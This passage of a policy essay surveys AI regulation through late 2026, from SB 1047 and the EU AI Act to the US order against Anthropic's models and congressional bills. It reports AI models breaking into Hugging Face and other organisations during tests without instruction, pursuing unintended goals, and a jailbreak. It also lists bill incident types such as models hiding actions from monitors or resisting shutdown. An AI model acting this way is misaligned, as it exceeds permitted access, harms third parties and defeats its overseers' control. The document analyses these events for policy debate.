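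The *Statement on Superintelligence* is almost as short as the 2023 sentence, but its background note and the signatories' comments add the argument that leading companies aim to build superintelligence within about a decade, that nobody knows how to control such a system, and that nobody could put it right if it went wrong. On the last point, Prince Harry said, "There is no second chance." Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Bengio as saying that scientists must first work out how to design systems that are incapable of harming people.

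That last step implies that waiting for harm would be fatal, because people can learn from a disaster, as Congress did with the drug laws, only if survivors can still pass laws. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous gradually, with smaller accidents along the way, can accept the first two steps and still prefer to regulate each problem as it appears.

The institute also published a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5 percent supported the present lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He counted everyone who did not support the present lack of regulation as an opponent of the race, so the 64 percent figure is a better measure of opposition.

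### SB 1047 and the veto

California came closest to turning this reasoning into strict law. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, so a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 35 trillion tokens would just reach the threshold for operations. No publicly known model had reached it when the legislature voted.

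The number came from President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report training runs of that size to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

SB 1047 would have required a company, before it began training a model, to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft, and be able to shut down every copy under its control. Before release, the company would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year, and it would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines could have reached 10 percent of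 the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 percent for later violations.

The bill thus restricted both development and release. In August 2024 Wiener weakened it by dropping a planned state agency and allowing fines only where a violation had done harm or posed an imminent threat. The penalties therefore depended partly on harm, although the bill was meant to prevent a first disaster. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had asked for enforcement to depend on outcomes, and after the changes it judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several of California's Democrats in Congress still opposed the bill. The legislature passed it at the end of August.

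Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI can do, but he agreed with the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

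Newsom's stated objection was to the bill's design, but the industry's opposition probably mattered at least as much to his veto as the computing threshold. His point about small models is an argument for a broader law, yet the law he signed a year later kept the same threshold. Earlier in the month of the veto, he had told a technology conference that he was weighing demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones and worried about a chilling effect on the industry.

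### Disclosure laws in California and New York

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In a June 2025 report, they recommended openness about safety practices, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. They added that doing nothing now would be very harmful if the people predicting the most extreme risks were right. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their advice, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

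SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. It leaves out the shutdown requirement, the outside audits and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A large developer must publish its method for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, defined as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. It must publish a safety report with each new frontier model. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers.

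Most of these duties fall only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. A company that published a weak plan and followed it would comply with the law.

New York weakened its bill in a similar way within a single year. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed it in December, after the sponsors agreed to remove the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The final version largely follows SB 53, but it requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the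 companies. The law takes effect in January 2027.

The most obvious reason these two laws passed without a disaster to prompt them is that they required less. Sixteen AI companies had already promised, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to publish frameworks of this kind, so the laws made an existing pledge mandatory, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The companies had also begun to supply evidence of the risk. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI tightened the safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. States had room to act because Congress had not, and the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. Anger over present harm may have helped a little too, since Newsom signed California's first chatbot law two weeks after SB 53.

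### Europe's systemic-risk rules

The EU's rules for the most capable models are stricter and passed earlier. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no provisions on general-purpose models. The European Parliament added duties for them in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made such models famous and Italy had suspended the chatbot. That November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules, partly to protect young European companies. The compromise reached in December put the heaviest duties on models with "systemic risk".

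The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below that line, and a company can argue that its model above the line poses no such risk. These exceptions partly answer Newsom's objection that size is a poor guide to danger. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft.

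Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk. It covers large effects on the European market and foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply, names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

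The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. From then, it can ask a company to withdraw a model and, if the company refuses, fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the American state laws, the AI Act therefore lets the Commission restrict a model's release because of what the model might do.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

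The US government acted first, using a law written for other purposes. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for defending computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026), the department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

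Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained in the letter that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made it possible to operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model.

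Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), describing the jailbreak as narrow and the flaws it had found as minor and already known. Anthropic later tested this claim and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, at least eight in all, could do the same.

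Neither side described an attack that anybody had carried out with Fable. The government restricted its release because of what the model could do, and in that respect the order followed the reasoning of the 2023 letter. But Lutnick was worried about hostile states using AI as a weapon, whereas the letter's signatories worried about people losing control of AI. The two concerns overlap, since a cyberattack on power or water supplies could kill many people. Still, the order is better evidence that a government can be persuaded by national security arguments than that it can be persuaded by arguments about extinction.

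Safety may also have been partly a pretext. The government was already fighting Anthropic in court, and had blacklisted it earlier in the year after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, denied in Congress in July that a phone call had prompted the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks and pointed to a testing centre within the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published an evaluation that would settle the matter.

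The legal basis was also shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets officials tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and since 2009 it had repeatedly advised that using software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

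Security experts and some members of Congress protested too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic, because defenders also use such models to find flaws. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for his criteria and evidence (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). One of their twelve questions was whether other models sold to the public had the same capability.

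On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models. ChatGPT returned to Italy after four weeks offline under a similar deal.

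### A voluntary system with a threat behind it

The episode gave developers a lasting reason to join the government's voluntary framework. Ten days before the order, Trump had signed a separate executive order calling for this framework, under which developers would show frontier models to the government up to 30 days before release. The executive order expressly did not create mandatory licensing. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed out. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already limited its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the government approved, at the administration's request.

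The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that the administration had not published the framework by October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Compared with what SB 1047 proposed, the United States ended up with a stronger power to delay a release and much weaker safeguards on how officials use that power.

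### Are these rules based on speculation?

Opponents of laws aimed at catastrophic AI risk object that legislators are basing regulation on guesses. Nuclear engineers can count accidents per reactor-year, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how likely one is.

A cheap rule can be worth having against an unlikely disaster. Suppose a law requiring companies to publish safety plans costs them $100 million a year in total. If the disaster would cost $1 billion, the law has to cut the yearly chance of it by ten percentage points to pay for itself. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, a cut of one in 10,000 is enough. But nobody has shown that publishing a safety plan reduces the risk by even that much. And when the loss is human extinction, the same arithmetic seems to justify almost any cost at almost any probability, so critics are right to ask for some evidence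 that the danger is real before accepting a ban.

Evidence for a restriction can be gathered before anyone is harmed. Testers can find out, for example, whether a model will write working attack code before anybody uses it for that. Anthropic's comparison with other models was a test of this kind, and it weakened the government's case. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the June order had no formal testing or agreed thresholds behind it. A law that required testing first would largely answer this objection, which is about acting on poor evidence.

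### Do they favour large firms?

Large companies can afford lawyers and safety staff, so critics suspect them of welcoming rules that smaller rivals cannot meet. Supporters usually point to the computing and revenue thresholds, which leave a start-up that spends a few million dollars on training outside all of these laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta also fought SB 1047, which makes it hard to argue that large companies were behind it.

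Start-ups argued more convincingly that Meta might stop releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, if it were held responsible for what other people did with them. Small companies that built on those models would then suffer, even though they weren't regulated themselves. Wiener's amendments eased this problem by making anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a large model responsible for the result, but the original developer remained responsible for cheaper modifications.

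Computing-power thresholds can protect small firms but still miss dangerous models. Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes that more efficient methods steadily reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, and that further training can make a model more capable without exceeding the threshold. It suggests using computing power only to decide which models to examine, then testing what those models can do.

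Official discretion is a worse problem than compliance costs because it lets officials favour one company over another. The James Madison Institute, which argued for voluntary testing instead, warned that any regulatory choke point would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. The June order supports that warning. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Yann LeCun, a former head of AI research at Meta, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had brought the order on himself through "ridiculous fear mongering". Amodei had written that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but he had tied that power to third-party assessments and protection against political favouritism, and the order came with neither. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress would have to write the standards if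 Washington wanted to switch frontier models on and off. Congress had not done so when the controls were lifted.

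## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models when they broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. No person had told them to do so. OpenAI disclosed the breach three weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models. The breach supports both the argument for restricting AI because of present harms and the argument for restricting it because of long-run catastrophic risk.

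People who argue from present harm could cite the breach as an actual break-in at a company, while those who argue from catastrophic risk could cite it as a case where a leading developer lost control of its own models and did not notice for several days.

The damage was limited. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models had obtained some private data from Hugging Face but that its own customers' data was not affected. Unlike the parents who campaigned for laws to restrict the chatbots they blamed, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, did not campaign against OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that he praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and called for defenders everywhere to have broad access to AI.

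Other developers soon disclosed similar break-ins, which Ortutay (2026) lists in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*. On 30 July Anthropic reported that its models had hacked three organisations, which it found by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Meta disclosed one case on 5 August. On 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. On 24 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a government portal for Medicare statistics in June. The portal held only aggregate figures, and his government said the agent had seen no personal information. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to tell Australia.

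By the end of September, AI models had broken into at least eight organisations and a government portal, but hardly any member of the public could claim to have been harmed. Anthropic did not name the organisations its models had hacked. The events were sudden and alarming, but they had no identifiable victims like those who had helped to pass the laws on chatbots and deepfakes.

### Two bills in two days

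Members of both parties introduced two bills in the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. They could move quickly because Congress already had proposals ready, as it had before the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The published text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face first reported an intrusion. The other bill, the FRONTIER Act, developed from a draft that the privacy professionals' association IAPP had discussed in June in *A view from DC*, comparing its audit requirement to one in an Illinois bill. According to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), Senator Mark Warner had also proposed, before OpenAI's disclosure, that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release.

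Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the Kill Switch Act. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would also have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

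The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- A model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

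After such an incident, the homeland security secretary could order the company to restrict or shut down the model. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, almost fifteen times the daily AI revenue of the smallest company covered.

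The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would rely mainly on audits. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. Its main duties would apply to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years. They would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it.

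A company could pass that audit by following a weak plan, and California's SB 53 has the same flaw. The bill goes further for the very largest developers. Organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess whether the plan and the way the company carried it out reduced the risk enough. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. This is a sensible aim, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, so two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

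The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Department suspend a model's deployment in an emergency, as Whitford (2026) reports in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*. After critics objected to an earlier version, its sponsors narrowed the parts that would override state laws.

### Would the bills have covered the breach?

Lieu presented the Kill Switch Act as an answer to a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails", but the bill might not have covered the breach. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were undergoing a structured test. The government could argue that the test ended once the models entered another company's systems, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have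 a reasonable defence. The sponsors worded the exclusion before they knew about a test that had spread beyond the laboratory, and it makes sense for tests that stay inside, where developers need to be free to provoke bad behaviour.

The FRONTIER Act is a better fit. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whereas SB 53 counts one only if it causes death or injury. The company would also have to explain in its plan how it decides whether to use a model internally, which matters because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. The emergency power would have been little use, though, because the bill defines deployment as making a model available to others.

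In *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), Peter Wallich, who used to work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, said most existing AI regulation was "fundamentally limited" because it did not cover what companies do with models internally. Rules that apply only once a model is released cannot prevent harm it does while its developer is still testing it.

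### Letters, subpoenas and a proposed ban

State officials could act without waiting for Congress. Fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI on 3 August to preserve its records of the incident and warned that the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, as Dempsey recounts in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena on 20 August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in early September and issued a subpoena on 30 September.

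In a letter of 10 August published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), 29 House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 numbered questions and called for hearings and federal rules. They asked how often its models had exceeded their permitted limits in the past year, and whether the company would keep pursuing self-improving AI before it had better safeguards. They described the events as "no ordinary cybersecurity incidents". Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that industry executives had already been pressing the company for more detail. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, two days after the members' deadline.

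In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who had led the August letter, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Of the proposals that followed the breach, it comes closest to what the 2025 superintelligence statement called for. It would also restrict development itself, whereas the Kill Switch and FRONTIER acts would let companies keep training more capable models.

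The magazine Reason objected that the ban would outlaw some existing AI systems. That is a serious problem for a law meant to prevent a future danger, although a ban that covered only systems that were already superintelligent would come too late to help. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

### What the companies promised

The White House did not endorse any of these bills. An official told Reuters in July that Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, was monitoring the situation. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that several large technology companies went to Washington on 4 August to review the draft of the government's voluntary framework for vetting new models, and that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Secretary of State Marco Rubio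 had told American diplomats to push back against talk of a technology "kill switch", which foreign governments feared after the June order against Anthropic. *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) mentions this instruction alongside Lieu's bill.

OpenAI restricted itself more than any government did. After the breach, it locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some training runs. On 26 September, a day after disclosing that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, it paused the training of its most advanced models. Two days later, it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The company imposed these restrictions within weeks of finding the problems, but it could lift them whenever it chose, and it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

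On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk. The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and form a board committee to review the findings. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. The part most relevant to the breach concerns protection against unintended access to computer systems, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

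Trump called the accord "morally binding", while House Speaker Mike Johnson described its commitments as voluntary. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) found that the accord's scope and enforcement were unclear. Trump planned a board of about ten people to oversee it.

The nuclear industry's own inspectors at INPO showed after Three Mile Island that voluntary oversight can work, and AI companies have a similar reason to watch one another. But the nuclear companies also answered to a regulator that could revoke their licences. No comparable agency backs the AI accord, and competition to release better models gives each company a reason to do the minimum.

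The accord does say that it might make sense to turn its steps into law "over time". It could make a law easier to pass, because a company that already has an independent auditor has less reason to fight a rule requiring one. Or it could make a law seem unnecessary, just as Carrigan thought symbolic reforms after an oil spill could delay stronger ones. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told Rugaber and colleagues that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

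### What is binding in December 2026

As of early December, Congress has not passed any restriction in response to the breach. In an August interview published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), Lieu said he wanted his bill passed by the end of the year. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

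The state subpoenas legally require OpenAI to hand over evidence, but not to change its models. AI companies are also subject to older laws, such as those on consumer protection, and to a few state laws on frontier models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) noted in July that lawmakers had not agreed on a federal framework, and they still have not.

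The EU's existing AI Act might apply. The EU's AI Office began asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in the autumn, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the inquiry as a test of the act. The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it asked for information and is assessing the replies. Among other things, it asked whether the break-ins had affected any organisations in the EU.

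To fine either company, the Commission would have to show that the act's exemption for research does not apply. Legal experts doubt that the act covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That reading has some merit, since risk assessments are partly meant to discover what a model might do before release. OpenAI may have another defence, because the Hugging Face breach took place in July, before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

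Regulators respond quickly only when they are confident that their legal powers cover the harm. Italy suspended ChatGPT ten days after a caching bug leaked users' data, under a law that plainly covered personal data and let the regulator order a temporary stop. The Commission has yet to open a case more than four months after OpenAI disclosed a far more unusual incident, and nobody has tested in court how far its newer law reaches.

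### Security failure or warning of worse

People disagree about what the Hugging Face breach means, even when they agree about what happened. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety testing company Apollo Research, told Kahn and Forlini that the breach should make people take loss of control seriously, because the models had done real harm that nobody intended. Wallich called it a clear warning shot. Connor Leahy of Control AI, a non-profit that campaigns against extinction risk from superintelligence, said people he had spoken to in Washington were already alarmed.

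Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher at IANS Research, strongly suspected that controls had failed in OpenAI's testing laboratory and asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data again. Ortutay reports that other critics of the industry also blamed lax security for many of the incidents. On this view, OpenAI was negligent in running a dangerous test without adequate containment, and the remedy is better security and perhaps a lawsuit.

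OpenAI has described the breach in both ways. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "significant security incident" on the day of the disclosure, as Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. In August the company called it a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and predicted that other developers' models would soon be as capable. That description serves OpenAI's interests because it makes the breach look like an industry-wide problem and draws attention away from the company's own mistakes. Kahn and Forlini also point out that admitting a model hacked a company on its own is a way of boasting about how capable the model is.

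The number of incidents is weaker evidence of a general problem than it appears, because the tests behind Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's disclosures all involved Irregular, a company that developers hire to test their models. Irregular said that Meta's case came from the same fault in the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed. A few mistakes at one contractor may therefore account for seven of the victims. The models in those tests had also been asked to break into something, and a misconfiguration let them reach real systems.

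Unlike the ChatGPT leak of 2023, these break-ins also depended on what the models could do, so poor security does not fully explain them. A weak model in a badly secured test would have failed the test. OpenAI's models were able to attack another company, and they did so in pursuit of a goal nobody had set them. Anthropic concluded in September that its own models, which had been told they were in a simulation, had discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

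Both explanations are probably right. OpenAI did not contain its models well enough, and the models did something dangerous once they had the chance. The disagreement is mostly about how long better containment will keep working. Sridhar Iyer of the security company Versa told Kahn and Forlini that controls must sit outside the model and work regardless of the instructions it receives. If developers can build such controls and keep them ahead of each new model, the breach was a security failure they can learn from. It was a warning of worse breaches if models get better at finding flaws faster than developers can fix them. The breach doesn't show which will happen, because it is evidence only that the controls in place in July 2026 failed.

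The two readings also support different restrictions. People who blame poor security would want audits, prompt reporting and liability for damage, most of which companies could accept without slowing down. Those who expect containment to fail would want a way to shut models down, or a limit on training them.

Hugging Face's experience suggests that some restrictions could make such attacks harder to fight. Its staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, because leading American models refused some of their requests, which resembled requests for help with an attack. Delangue argued that defenders need open models without such limits. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford expected governments to restrict open models, but said that "disarming people creates an obligation to defend them". He is right that a government can't reasonably take away the tools companies use to protect themselves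 without offering something in their place.

### Could a crisis overcome the president?

In November, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January 2027. Pandey expects regulating the AI industry to be a priority, with support from some populist Republicans. Trahan plans one bill requiring independent experts to test leading models and another clarifying when companies are liable for what their AI systems do. Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath. In October, Democratic committee leaders asked five companies to report cases in which their AI tools acted in ways their designers had not intended, and from January they will be able to demand answers. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the Trump administration.

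A Reuters report in Claims Journal gives one reason to think they might succeed anyway. Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the investment bank Raymond James, argued that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, and that legislation was much more likely than people thought. The report also mentions a poll in which most voters wanted new AI rules.

The July breach was a partial test of this view. It was alarming, several proposals were ready with sponsors from both parties, and new disclosures continued for two months. Trump still said on 29 September that he would "never stifle" the technology, and Congress passed nothing. Mills could answer that the breach was not yet a crisis. That may be true, but his prediction is hard to check if any event that changes nothing can later be called too small to count.

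Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, which is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. With the barest majorities, Democrats would need 72 Republicans in the House and 16 in the Senate. Most bills already need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so an override there would take only seven more. But in the House, many Republicans would have to defy a president of their own party.

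In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post. Congress overrode him within days, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. This was the only override of his ten first-term vetoes, and it succeeded because members of both parties wanted the rest of the bill. Mills suggested that Democrats could similarly put AI rules into bills that Congress must pass every year. A short provision on audits or incident reporting might survive in such a bill, but a ban on superintelligence almost certainly would not.

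A crisis might also change Trump's mind. Although his administration is generally hostile to regulation, it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. A serious attack by an AI system could lead him to use such powers again within hours, without waiting for Congress. But such a restriction, like the Obama administration's orders after the Gulf spill, would last only as long as a president wanted it.

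Mills is probably right that a crisis would make legislation much more likely, but the crisis would have to hurt people whom voters could identify, or cost voters a noticeable amount of money. Democrats also have limited time to use the incidents of 2026. Public concern faded within eleven months of the Gulf spill, and the new Congress will begin almost six months after OpenAI's disclosure. Further break-ins could keep the public concerned, as repeated oil spills did in 1989 and 1990.

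## Does talk of extinction crowd out concern about present harm?

Campaigners against present harm and people who fear an AI catastrophe often want to restrain the same companies. Yet many who work on present harm think warnings of extinction hinder them by using up attention, money and legislative time. If they are right, each success for one argument for restricting AI makes success harder for the other.

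### The complaint and the reply

The complaint became common in 2023, after the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called the warnings "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that was taking over the discussion of what regulation needs to solve. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, said the science-fiction story "distracts us from those tractable areas that we could start working on today". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that ranking hypothetical harm above existing harm "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

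Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a fuller version of the argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*. They argued that governments can pass only so many laws a year, and that researchers and funders also have to choose their priorities. People take cues from one another about what matters, so public attention gathers on a few subjects. Making the prevention of extinction a global priority would therefore take effort away from surveillance, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. Rules for the two kinds of risk could also conflict. A ban on publishing models openly might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

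The essay claims that talk of extinction impairs work on present harm, but that work on present harm does not impair work on preventing extinction. This difference doesn't follow from limited attention, since an hour that a committee spends on deepfakes is an hour it can't spend on catastrophe. The claim depends on two further beliefs, that extinction is very unlikely and that work on present harm would help to prevent it anyway.

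People at technology companies have also complained that talk of extinction distracts from present harm, although critics often say that such talk suits those companies. One of the essay's four authors is a vice president at Google, and Nick Clegg made the complaint in November 2023, when he was Meta's president of global affairs. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords also said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

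People who fear catastrophe reply that one worry about AI usually strengthens another. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that claims of distraction are occasionally true but that we should generally assume they are false. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a response to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday, recommends that people working on short-term and long-term risks form one community. It also argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. That argument is a good reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't show that the discussion takes no attention away from present harms.

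### Experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the complaint on a total of 10,800 people. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. The first experiment used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. All three ran between February and June 2024.

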